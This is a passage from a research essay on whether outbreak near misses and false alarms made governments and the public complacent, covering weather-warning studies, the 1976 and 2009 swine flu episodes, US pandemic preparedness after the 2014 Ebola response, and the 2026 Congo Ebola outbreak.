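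But near misses also show that dangerous years are common. Grilo estimates how often dangerous years occur and how likely one is to end in catastrophe, using a version of the rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record. With even odds as the starting assumption for both, a 20-year record with no dangerous years gives a 50% chance that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe and a 2.3% chance of a catastrophe next year. If those 20 years include three near misses, the first figure falls to 20% but the second rises to 3.6%. A health minister could therefore reasonably think each outbreak is less likely to become a disaster than once feared, and still want to spend more on preparing for the next one.

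This calculation assumes that all dangerous years are alike, and a lower estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for the vehicles in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019), which estimates the risk that a European cargo spacecraft would explode on re-entering the atmosphere. Experts' opinions implied a risk of about 17%. After all five spacecraft had re-entered without exploding, the average estimate fell to 10%, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. That range is wide even after five successes with the same type of vehicle, whereas SARS, MERS and Ebola were only three outbreaks of three different diseases.

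We can learn even less from the record about kinds of pathogen that have not yet appeared. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. The "missing mass" is the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample, and no method can reliably estimate it to within a given percentage of its true value without further assumptions about how the probabilities are distributed. For outbreaks, those assumptions have to come from biology, such as what virologists know about how other respiratory viruses spread.

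A lower estimate also depends on the defences having stayed the same. Singapore's success against SARS in 2003 would have been good evidence that it could contain another outbreak a year later, because many of the same doctors and contact tracers would still have been at work. It would be weaker evidence 17 years later, unless the government had kept training their replacements.

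## Did repeated outbreak scares make people stop listening to warnings?

An outbreak that ends without disaster can make people trust their defences too much, or distrust the people who warned them. After SARS, someone in a country with few cases might have concluded that health workers had stopped a dangerous virus, or that scientists and journalists had exaggerated the danger. Either conclusion would be a reason to worry less about the next outbreak.

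### Different reasons for ignoring a warning

People with near-miss complacency accept that the threat was real but believe somebody has dealt with it, whereas people affected by the cry-wolf effect doubt that it was ever real and so take the next warning less seriously. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the cry-wolf effect in Carnation, a small town in Washington State where an evacuation alarm sounded repeatedly. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents, but nobody came.

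One outbreak can cause both reactions, even in the same person. A health minister could believe both that contact tracers saved the country from SARS and that predictions of a worldwide catastrophe were absurd.

The remedies differ and can work against each other. Someone who thinks a warning was false needs to hear why it was reasonable at the time and how uncertain the experts were. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends this kind of transparency to reduce scepticism. Someone who thinks the threat has been handled needs to hear how easily the defences could have failed. If critics accused a health agency of exaggerating SARS, it could truthfully reply that isolation had stopped a dangerous virus. That might restore trust in its warnings, but it would also encourage people to expect isolation to stop the next virus, unless the agency added that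 SARS patients were barely infectious before they fell ill.

Alarm fatigue has a different cause, the number of alerts, and can occur even if every alert is true. Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, studied 528 doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers in the county that includes Seattle. The researchers sent most of them occasional messages about real public health events and telephoned 5 to 10 days later to ask what the messages had been about. For every additional message a week from the local health department, the odds of remembering the topic fell by 41.2%. If 60 out of 100 people would normally have remembered it, one more message a week would reduce that to about 47. The researchers did not control how many messages the department sent, and people may forget a message without having ignored it. Still, the result suggests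 that an agency facing alarm fatigue should send fewer messages and coordinate them better, even if people trust it.

People may also ignore a warning they believe. *The conflict between personal interests and group interests during a pandemic* (Mu, Chen and Kaplan, 2025) describes online experiments about an epidemic in which some participants kept working even when the disease was severe and staying home would have been better for society. Poor compliance alone is therefore not evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

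### Evidence from weather warnings

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the best-known early experiments on false alarms, described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They tended to show less fear the second time, judging by measures such as heart rate. But people who feel less afraid do not necessarily take fewer precautions.

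In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 students act as a company that salts roads before a frost. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted in a frost brought a $5,000 penalty. Some students received advice from a computer program on when to salt. Students trusted the program less and followed its advice less often when 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%).

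False alarms had a moderate effect, and the researchers called them a "subtle contributing factor" in InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Telling students the probability of frost improved compliance more than reducing false alarms did.

The costs in this experiment also show why a good warning system produces many false alarms. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. In the experiment this threshold was $1,000/$5,000, or 20%, so a company would be right to salt at a 25% chance of frost, even though it would waste its money three times out of four. For pandemics the threshold could be much lower. If preparing costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of $100 billion, a government should act on any warning with a probability above 1%.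 If each warning has a probability of 2%, 49 out of 50 will be followed by no pandemic and will look like mistakes to the public.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them a source of evidence from real emergencies. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. These effects are large, but the study did not measure how people responded to warnings, so it is only an inference that they ignored them.

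In a later study, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done in response. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The study estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action. But residents seemed largely unaware of the false alarms. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although official figures showed that over half of warnings in most areas were false alarms. If false alarms made people distrust warnings, residents would presumably have noticed them, so something else about these counties may explain part of the result.

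*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys about tornado warnings, covering more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones.

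Hurricane Bertha was a clearer test, because everybody on the South Carolina coast knew it had missed them. The governor ordered evacuations for Bertha in 1996 and for Hurricane Fran later that year, but both storms struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reported that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. About three-quarters had made the same choice both times, and only a few of those who planned to stay next time mentioned earlier false alarms.

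Fran was the stronger storm, so its greater danger could have hidden some cry-wolf effect. Dow also noticed that officials had lost credibility. Residents relied more on the Weather Channel, and fewer than 2% of those undecided about a future evacuation said their decision would depend on official orders. They could stop trusting the governor and still evacuate because they had another source. With a new virus, journalists and the public depend largely on the same few agencies and experts, so a loss of trust could do more damage.

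False alarms probably make some people less responsive to warnings, but the effect is inconsistent and often small. It is unclear how well these results apply to outbreaks, which prompt far fewer warnings than storms do.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In January 1976, influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died in early February. Laboratories identified a swine flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

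Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. The government then suspended the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The virus had infected about 230 soldiers but never caused an outbreak outside the base.

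This fits the cry-wolf effect much better than near-miss complacency. The virus had disappeared before anyone received the vaccine, so nobody could credit the campaign with stopping it. Unlike most false alarms from weather forecasters, the warning also led to a measure that harmed people, which gave Americans a reason to distrust vaccines as well as predictions.

The warning could still have been reasonable even though the pandemic never came, because even a small chance of another 1918 pandemic could justify making a vaccine. The government could have stored the vaccine until the virus appeared elsewhere. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the response for the health secretary, criticized officials for making a single decision to produce and use the vaccine, without planning when to reconsider it.

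The affair also harmed the people who gave the warning. David Sencer, the CDC director who had recommended the campaign, lost his job in 1977. Officials who remember this may hesitate to raise the next alarm, so a cry-wolf effect could weaken the response even if the public would still listen.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

A new H1N1 influenza virus, or swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009. WHO raised its pandemic alert to the highest level on 11 June. *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention* gives an official count of 18,036 deaths by May 2010. The true number was much higher, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) uses an estimate of 284,000. The pandemic warning was therefore correct, but people who had expected something like 1918 could easily remember it as a false alarm.

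Many governments had ordered millions of vaccine doses that arrived after infections had peaked, leaving them with large unused stocks. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, called the outbreak a false pandemic and accused drug companies of influencing WHO. In June 2010, a report for the Assembly criticized WHO for a lack of transparency. That month, an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* reported that companies that sold influenza drugs had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's earlier influenza guidance. Critics also pointed out that WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

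WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions, and WHO said that severity had never been part of its formal definition of a pandemic. An independent committee led by Fineberg, who had examined the 1976 campaign, reviewed the response. In 2011 it rejected the accusation of a false alarm and reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticized WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for having no consistent way to describe severity. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic and that the mild one had not shown the system to be strong.

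Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1*, surveyed the same 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and spring 2010. Trust declined in seven of the eight institutions they asked about. WHO, the drug industry and medical organizations had the largest declines, though WHO was still among the most trusted. In the second survey, half the participants rated their trust in these institutions on swine flu and the other half on bird flu. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, which suggests that the loss of trust extended beyond one disease. The survey cannot separate the effect of the pandemic's mild outcome from that of widespread worries about the vaccine.

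Many people in Britain were sceptical about swine flu before they could know that the pandemic would be mild. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* (Rubin, Finn and colleagues, 2015) combined 39 telephone surveys of 42,420 people, conducted from May 2009 to February 2010. Overall, 55.1% agreed that "too much fuss" was being made about swine flu. Agreement varied somewhat but was common from the start, before the first British death. People who agreed were more likely to say they knew a lot about the outbreak, yet they answered fewer factual questions correctly.

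Earlier scares such as SARS and bird flu could have caused this scepticism, but the surveys included no questions about them. Or people may doubt most health warnings. If so, similar doubts about another disease in a later survey would not show that swine flu had caused them.

### Appeals to past scares in early 2020

The clearest reported example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister. In 2021 his former chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, told MPs that Johnson had called COVID-19 "just a scare story" and "the new swine flu" in February 2020, according to BBC News' *Cummings on Johnson reaction to Covid outbreak in UK*.

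Cummings also said, as the Irish radio station Nova reported, that some officials did not think it would help to have Johnson chair meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, if he was going to tell everyone "it's swine flu, don't worry about it". If this is accurate, the memory of 2009 affected how the prime minister took part in the early response. But the account comes only from Cummings, who was speaking more than a year later about a former employer with whom he had fallen out. The government declined to deny the "scare story" remark but did not confirm it. The Institute for Government's *The Covid failures according to Dominic Cummings* casts doubt on other parts of his testimony, especially his explanation for a trip he had made during lockdown.

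Wodarg also returned to the subject, arguing by March 2020 that fear of the new coronavirus was exaggerated, as he believed fear of swine flu had been. His videos reached a large audience in Germany. He was reusing an argument from the 2009 controversy, but its reach does not show that it changed anyone's mind, because people who already opposed restrictions had an obvious reason to share it.

Governments can also cite an earlier outbreak to calm people while taking strong action. On 8 February 2020, Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, told the public that the country was much better prepared than it had been for SARS and that the new virus seemed far less deadly. The government had raised its alert level the day before and was already tracing and quarantining contacts. A historian who read only the reassuring parts of the speech might mistake them for evidence of complacency.

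Much of the official reassurance rested on claims that the virus was under control, not that the warnings were false alarms. Quartz's *Why governments shouldn't claim coronavirus is under control* reported that in late February the White House insisted the virus was contained while the CDC was telling Americans to prepare for it to spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* found that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, partly because the health department gave misleading assurances. Telling ministers that a danger is under control encourages near-miss complacency, even if they do not think scientists are raising a false alarm.

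There is little direct survey evidence that memories of past scares made the public ignore COVID-19. The Chinese questionnaires and the interviews with health workers in Sierra Leone showed no clear sign of a cry-wolf effect, but both came from countries where an earlier outbreak had done serious harm.

The best evidence of an effect on decisions is the influenza plan that the UK government adopted in 2011. According to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the mild 2009 pandemic had "lulled" the country into a false sense of security. The plan aimed to limit the harm from a pandemic virus but not to suppress its spread, and it was still in force when COVID-19 arrived.

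Even so, British planners still took the threat of a severe pandemic seriously. In the plan, they asked local authorities to prepare for as many as 315,000 additional deaths, several hundred times the 457 that Britain had officially recorded in 2009. But they assumed that the pandemic would be influenza and that nobody could stop it from spreading. Greater trust in warnings would not have corrected that assumption.

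## What happened to United States preparedness after the 2014 Ebola response?

Critics say the United States government built defences after Ebola and dismantled them once the fear had passed. They are right about much of the dismantling, but officials rarely gave an earlier success as their reason for it. This charge is easier to check than the one against British planners, who prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, because there are dated records of appropriations, offices and staff.

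### Dallas and the emergency money

Thomas Eric Duncan flew from Liberia to Dallas in September 2014, several days before he felt ill. On 25 September he went to a hospital with a fever, and staff sent him home with antibiotics. He came back by ambulance three days later, and on 30 September he became the first person diagnosed with Ebola in the United States. He died on 8 October. Two nurses who had cared for him, Nina Pham and Amber Vinson, caught the virus and recovered.

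The hospital failed to recognize Ebola at Duncan's first visit, and until his second he was ill in an apartment with his partner and members of her family. None of them caught the disease, mainly because Ebola patients are not very infectious in the first days of illness. With a virus that spread easily at that stage, the same mistake could have caused an outbreak.

The nurses' infections quickly led CDC to tighten its guidance, according to the Alliance for Health Policy's *Ebola Toolkit* (2023). The new version required anyone treating an Ebola patient to train repeatedly and to show that they could put on and take off protective equipment correctly. The nurses went to special units near Washington and in Atlanta. The unit near Washington had only two suitable beds.

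Federal and state governments also applied conflicting quarantine rules. On 17 October, President Barack Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer and former White House official, as Ebola response coordinator to make the agencies work together. Klain left in February 2015.

The health policy organization KFF traces the money in *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026). From March to August 2014, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) reported only $21 million for the response. In November the White House asked Congress for $6.2 billion in emergency money, and in December Congress approved $5.4 billion, of which $3.7 billion was for work abroad. The cases in Dallas were not the only cause of this increase, since Obama had offered to send troops to West Africa in September, before Duncan's diagnosis.

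Most of the $5.4 billion was for fighting the epidemic, but nearly $600 million went to a five-year package for preventing later ones. It paid for CDC's work on the Global Health Security Agenda, a pact begun in 2014 in which more than 60 countries agreed to improve how they detect and stop outbreaks. The funding was due to run out at the end of September 2019.

American agencies judged their response favourably. CDC's *Early Identification and Prevention of the Spread of Ebola* described how the agency sent a test for the virus to public health laboratories and formed teams that could reach a hospital with an Ebola patient within 24 hours. It concluded that the country was "now better prepared to address the next global infectious disease threat". That claim was reasonable for another disease like Ebola, but much less certain for a virus that spreads before symptoms appear.

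IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Responding to Global Health Crises* credited the American disaster team in West Africa with helping to bring the epidemic under control, although the team deployed five months after the first reported cases. In one of the most visible parts of the response, American soldiers built 11 treatment units in Liberia, but these treated only 28 Ebola patients because most opened after the epidemic there had peaked. The United States also paid for laboratories, contact tracing and safe burials, which probably did more.

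Hospital administrators also grew more confident. In a survey by the health department's inspector general, 71% said their hospitals had been unprepared for Ebola in 2014, but only 14% said they were still unprepared for such diseases in 2017. But ContagionLive's *Ebola Readiness*, subtitled "A False Sense of Security?", reported improvement in some areas and a "vast gap" in others. These are signs that people felt safer, but none of the agencies or writers argued that the country could therefore spend less.

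### When did the White House directorate begin?

The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. Its staff work in directorates, each led by a senior director. The directorate for global health security and biodefense was meant to watch for dangerous outbreaks and get the departments of health, defence and state to respond together.

This directorate dates to 2016, though some accounts say 2014. The earlier date probably comes from the epidemic that prompted it, or from Klain's appointment as coordinator, since he eventually worked through a position at the NSC. A few NSC officials were also working on biological threats in 2014, including Beth Cameron, who later led the directorate. But Klain's post was temporary, and until 2016 no permanent directorate had pandemics as its main responsibility.

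Its creation is evidence against immediate complacency. Officials concluded that the government should not have to improvise a coordinator during the next outbreak, even though the Ebola epidemic had just ended and the White House could have treated its coordinator as a temporary emergency measure.

### The five-year money and the CDC cut that did not happen

In January 2018, with less than two years of the Ebola package left, the head of CDC's Center for Global Health warned that the agency might have to shrink its work abroad. Without new money, it would concentrate on 10 priority countries and plan to end its programs in 39 others. The official blamed the dwindling emergency funds and did not suggest that the work was no longer needed.

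Two years later, as COVID-19 spread, politicians said this plan had been carried out. Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate on 24 February 2020 that CDC had been forced to reduce its work from 49 countries to 10. Three days later, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that President Donald Trump had closed 37 of 47 programs. FactCheck.org's article *False Claim About CDC's Global Anti-Pandemic Work* traced the claim to the news reports of early 2018. CDC told the site that Congress had added money for global health security to the agency's regular budget, so the cut had not happened.

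The budget figures support CDC's account. Its funding for global public health protection, not counting what remained of the Ebola package, was $58 million in fiscal year 2017. It rose to around $108 million in each of the next two years and $183 million in 2020. If CDC had spent the $600 million evenly, the package would have added about $120 million a year, bringing the 2017 total to roughly $178 million. By this estimate, regular money had replaced almost all of the temporary money by 2020. Funding may still have dipped in between, because CDC probably did not spend the package evenly.

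CDC also said that it was working in more than 60 countries, but that number is not comparable with the 49 in the plan because it includes programs against HIV, malaria and other diseases. A better comparison is the number of countries receiving the most support for preparedness, which was 17 in 2017 and 19 in 2020.

This episode is hard to describe as American complacency. In years without a major outbreak at home, Congress made temporary funding regular, and the administration requested a further increase, to $225 million, for fiscal year 2021. People who repeat the figure of 49 to 10 are treating a warning about future cuts as a cut that happened.

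### May 2018

On 8 May 2018, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in Équateur province. That day, the White House asked Congress to cancel about $15 billion in unspent money, including $252 million from the 2014 Ebola appropriation. Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who led the NSC directorate, left his post the same day.

The White House justified cancelling the $252 million by saying that the Ebola response had largely concluded. Of the reasons given for decisions in these years, this one comes closest to citing past success. But saying that one emergency is over is different from claiming that the country's defences will stop the next, and budget officials have an ordinary reason to reclaim money left over from a finished emergency.

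On 5 June, the White House dropped the $252 million in unspent Ebola money and some other items from its request to cancel funds. Health workers contained the Équateur outbreak by the end of July, but in August a separate and much larger one began in eastern Congo. It lasted 22 months and killed 2,287 people. USAID reported $98 million in support over the first 11 months, which KFF says came from the unspent Ebola money. The administration did not need to ask Congress for an emergency appropriation. By the end of 2019, US support for this outbreak had coincidentally also reached $252 million.

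Ziemer had no successor. John Bolton, who had become Trump's national security adviser in April, was reducing the number of NSC directorates. He merged global health security and biodefense with the teams responsible for arms control and for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Some of Ziemer's staff moved to the merged directorate and others left.

The administration's reason was efficiency. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate, argued in March 2020 that the NSC had become bloated, that the work of the three teams overlapped, and that biodefense experts had remained in place. Bolton also denied that streamlining had weakened the country's defences, saying that global health had stayed a priority and that the NSC's experts had been critical to handling the Ebola crisis of 2018 and 2019. That success came after the reorganization, so it cannot have been his reason for it.

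Morrison was answering Cameron, who had argued three days earlier that the change had left no clear White House structure to lead the response when COVID-19 appeared, and that this had wasted valuable time. They disagree less about the facts than it may seem. The White House kept some of the experts, as Morrison said, but it abolished the only senior post whose holder had pandemics as a main responsibility. A director who also handles nuclear and chemical weapons may be slower to notice a new disease, or have less time to press other departments to act on it.

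The 2018–2020 Ebola response gives some support to Cameron's side. No NSC official led it, so departments and agencies coordinated most of it themselves, and CDC did not activate its emergency operations centre until 10 months after the first confirmed cases. But the outbreak was also hard to reach, for reasons a senior director in Washington could not have changed. KFF's *The Latest Ebola Outbreaks* described about 100 armed groups in the affected province, and security concerns kept American staff away from the front lines.

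Better international defences were another reason to think the United States could do less. KFF (2018) noted in May 2018 that some people wanted a stronger American response to the Équateur outbreak, but that WHO and other partners were acting much faster than in 2014. That observation was sound for Ebola, and an official could have used it to justify a smaller American role, though neither Bolton nor Morrison did.

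Trump came nearer to the reasoning that critics suspect when a reporter asked him in February 2020 about proposed cuts to health agencies. He said that some of the people affected had not been used for many years and that the government could get them back quickly if needed. This treats a quiet period as evidence that a defence is unnecessary, but people who prepare for emergencies would be idle then, however great the danger. He was speaking almost two years after the reorganization, and it is uncertain whether he or anyone else had thought this way in 2018.

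### Rebuilt after COVID-19 and emptied again

President Joe Biden restored the NSC directorate in January 2021, and Cameron returned to lead it. A president can abolish an NSC directorate unilaterally, so Congress tried to make the arrangement harder to undo. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 required the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Goodman, in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, reported that Congress was responding to mistakes in the COVID-19 response. A perceived failure had also led the government to expand its preparedness structures in 2016.

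The office started work in 2023 and coordinated the government's responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. Nikki Romanik, who helped lead it, gives a figure of more than 20 in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* (2025). The counts may differ because White House offices often borrow staff from other departments.

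When Trump returned to office in January 2025, six people remained in the pandemic office, and all had left by the end of June. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, handled pandemics at the NSC with a small team until he resigned in July. News outlets often described him as the head of the pandemic office, but Romanik writes that he never took the post. His departure left both the office and the NSC's biosecurity directorate empty. The law that required the office to exist did not make the president appoint anyone to run it.

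The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, with Ebola spreading in the Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of it. The administration also brought back Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, as the NSC's director for bioresponse. The pandemic office, which once had 15 people, now has only Brenner. Reports that it has two staff members also count Idowu, who works for the NSC.

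The White House told NOTUS that the NSC and two other White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, and that Brenner was there to help with several ongoing outbreaks. Morrison made a similar defence in 2020, that the work continued under another name. The administration said it was correcting the "damaging Biden approach" of long lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and did not point to earlier successes. Officials who think the last response did more harm than good may distrust the people who ran it and see little reason to keep their offices, even if they expect the next virus to be dangerous.

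Outside evidence suggests that the work has suffered. In 2025 Trump ordered new guidelines for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90 to 180 days. The guidelines were still unfinished a year later, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible. The Daily Beast, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the White House had relied on a changing group of junior, part-time and borrowed staff to handle biological threats. In the summer of 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant.

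The administration made much larger changes to the agencies that respond to outbreaks abroad than to the small pandemic office. In 2025 it dissolved USAID, which had led the American responses to the two earlier large Ebola outbreaks, and moved its remaining responsibilities to the State Department. In January 2025 Trump had ordered foreign aid suspended on the grounds that the aid system did not serve American interests. On the same day he announced that the United States would leave WHO, complaining among other things that it had mishandled COVID-19. He justified both decisions by alleging failure or waste, so neither is good evidence of near-miss complacency.

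### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo told WHO about a possible outbreak on 5 May 2026, and laboratories confirmed Ebola on 15 May. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine or treatment existed. WHO's director-general declared an international emergency two days later, before its committee of experts had met. In July, researchers began testing vaccines and treatments on people.

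The number of cases has grown quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | 3,200 | 1,405 |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 |
| 24 November | 12,021 | 5,904 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The July figures come from KFF, those for September and December from WHO, and those for November from Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026). From early September to early December, health workers confirmed an average of about 67 new cases a day, and the rate in the last eight days was almost the same. A steady rate suggests that each patient infects about one other person on average, so the outbreak is no longer accelerating but is not shrinking either. Limited testing could also hold the count down, which would mean the outbreak is worse than these figures show.

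By WHO's latest account, the virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 health zones it had reached. Over the previous eight weeks, health workers had followed up 79% to 84% of patients' known contacts, below their target of 95%. Some contacts are never identified. Fighting, displacement and lack of transport hinder contact tracing, and AP's *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) also mentions misinformation and violence against health teams. On 18 November, WHO's director-general confirmed that the outbreak was still an international emergency. WHO and Africa's disease-control agency estimate that the response will need $1.58 billion from November 2026 to May 2027.

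### A fast American response through a different organization

KFF published its comparison of the three large Ebola responses in July 2026, when critics were blaming cuts in American aid for the outbreak. Turse (2026), in *Trump Administration Tries to Shift Blame for Ebola Response*, reported that the administration had cut support for front-line health workers in Central Africa. KFF found that the United States began to respond within days, as it had in 2014 and 2018, and promised more money early on than in either case, but that the organization behind the response had changed greatly.

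| | West Africa, from 2014 | Eastern Congo, from 2018 | Congo, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC activated its emergency centre | 110 days after the first confirmed cases | About 10 months after | 2 days after |
| Early US money | $21 million in about six months | $98 million in 11 months | $375 million pledged in five weeks |
| US share of international funding | 41% | 34% | 41% of pledges |
| Lead agency | USAID | USAID | State Department |
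| White House coordination | Ebola coordinator from October 2014 | No leader at the NSC | None at first; an NSC director from July 2026 |
| US membership of WHO | Yes | Yes | No |

The early funding is impressive, but some of the difference reflects the size of the outbreak. West Africa had about 1,700 reported cases when WHO declared an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after the outbreak became public. The Congo had almost twice as many cases ten weeks after laboratories confirmed the virus. Pledged money is also not necessarily spent. By 12 June, the State Department had committed $270 million.

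In late June, the White House asked Congress for another $1.4 billion. *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress* (Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that $800 million was for humanitarian crises, including supplies, contact tracing and a quarantine centre in Kenya for Americans exposed to the virus. Another $500 million was for global health security. Congress had not approved the request by the end of July. In 2014, Congress approved most of Obama's request in about a month, but Ebola had already reached Dallas by then.

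KFF thought the lack of a clear coordinator could become a bigger problem if the outbreak lasted, because more agencies would get involved. Leaving WHO could also make it harder to share information. The break is incomplete, though, because CDC is helping lead surveillance and laboratory work under the response plan that WHO wrote with the Congo and Africa's disease-control agency.

KFF measures speed only from when the outbreak was reported or confirmed, so its figures cannot show whether cuts to health programs delayed discovery, which is the more serious accusation. A rough calculation suggests that the virus had been spreading unnoticed for some time. If cases double every 11 days, as they would for an Ebola virus with an R0 of 2, growing from one case to 3,200 takes about 128 days. Counting back from 25 July gives a start in the second half of March, about eight weeks before confirmation.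 The start would be later if cases grew faster and earlier if some cases were missed.

A delay of eight weeks would not by itself prove that American cuts were responsible. Ebola spread unnoticed in West Africa for about three months while USAID still existed, although the agency and CDC had very few staff in the affected countries. American health funding for the Congo was also higher in fiscal year 2025 ($165.8 million) than in 2018 ($146.4 million). But the 2025 figure includes several months before the cuts began, and most of the money was for diseases such as malaria and HIV. In February 2026 the two governments had agreed that American funding would fall over time and the Congo would take over more of the work.

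The administration was much stricter at the border than its predecessors. In 2014 the government directed most travellers from West Africa through five airports for checks, and health departments then monitored those at risk. In 2026 it barred anyone who had recently been in the Congo, including American citizens, from entering on a commercial flight. Officials said they did not want to bring infected Americans home for treatment.

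After 2014, the United States began building a national network of special units for Ebola patients, and by 2026 there were 13. Polity's *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (2026) describes an American doctor, Patrick LaRochelle, who learned in May that he had been exposed to the virus in a Congolese mining town. He expected to fly home, as he had after a similar scare in 2018, and at least three of the units had agreed to treat him and an infected colleague. Instead, the administration sent two infected American health workers to Germany and seven aid workers to quarantine in Kenya. These decisions show that the government feared Ebola at home and was unwilling to rely on the defences it had built against it.

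## Did the places that suffered most prepare best for COVID-19?

Most of the places where SARS or MERS spread through hospitals prepared better for COVID-19 than the United States and Britain, which had barely suffered. This fits the idea that a painful near miss makes people feel vulnerable, while a painless one makes them feel resilient. But Toronto's record was mixed, and some countries did well without having suffered at all.

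### South Korea before and after MERS

South Korea is an especially useful case because its damaging MERS outbreak followed a SARS outbreak that did little harm. In 2003 it had three probable cases of SARS and no deaths. It set up a division for outbreak emergencies in 2007, after WHO asked countries to plan for pandemics, but this did not prevent the MERS outbreak of 2015. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (2022), which compares South Korea with Canada and the United States, reports that superspreaders caused 83% of transmission in the MERS outbreak and that the country lost $2.6 billion in tourism.

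After MERS, South Korea's government drew up a list of 48 tasks. It designated 20 regional hospitals for infectious diseases, with negative-pressure rooms that keep contaminated air from escaping. It also looked at the custom of relatives visiting and nursing patients in hospital. New legal powers let contact tracers use credit card records, phone locations and security camera footage, overriding parts of the country's privacy law. Regulators gained a faster way to approve tests in an emergency. In 2017 the disease-control agency began work on a general test for coronaviruses.

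South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. By 31 January, 18 sites could run a test that gave results in six hours. Officials had already asked private companies to make test kits, and approved the first kit on 4 February. Within about a month the country was testing 10,000 people a day, some of them at drive-through centres. When hospitals ran short of beds in March, companies such as Samsung and LG lent their training facilities, and 15 of these facilities admitted more than 3,000 patients in three weeks.

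Some of South Korea's response to COVID-19 had little to do with MERS. Planners first discussed drive-through centres in 2018 as a way to hand out antidotes after a bioterrorist attack. Many Koreans already wore masks against air pollution, and the country had more hospital beds per person than almost any other rich country. But its geography and hospital beds had not prevented the MERS outbreak, so they cannot fully explain why it did so much better in 2020. The reforms after MERS are a more likely reason, although testing technology had also improved and a different government was in power.

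### Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore after SARS

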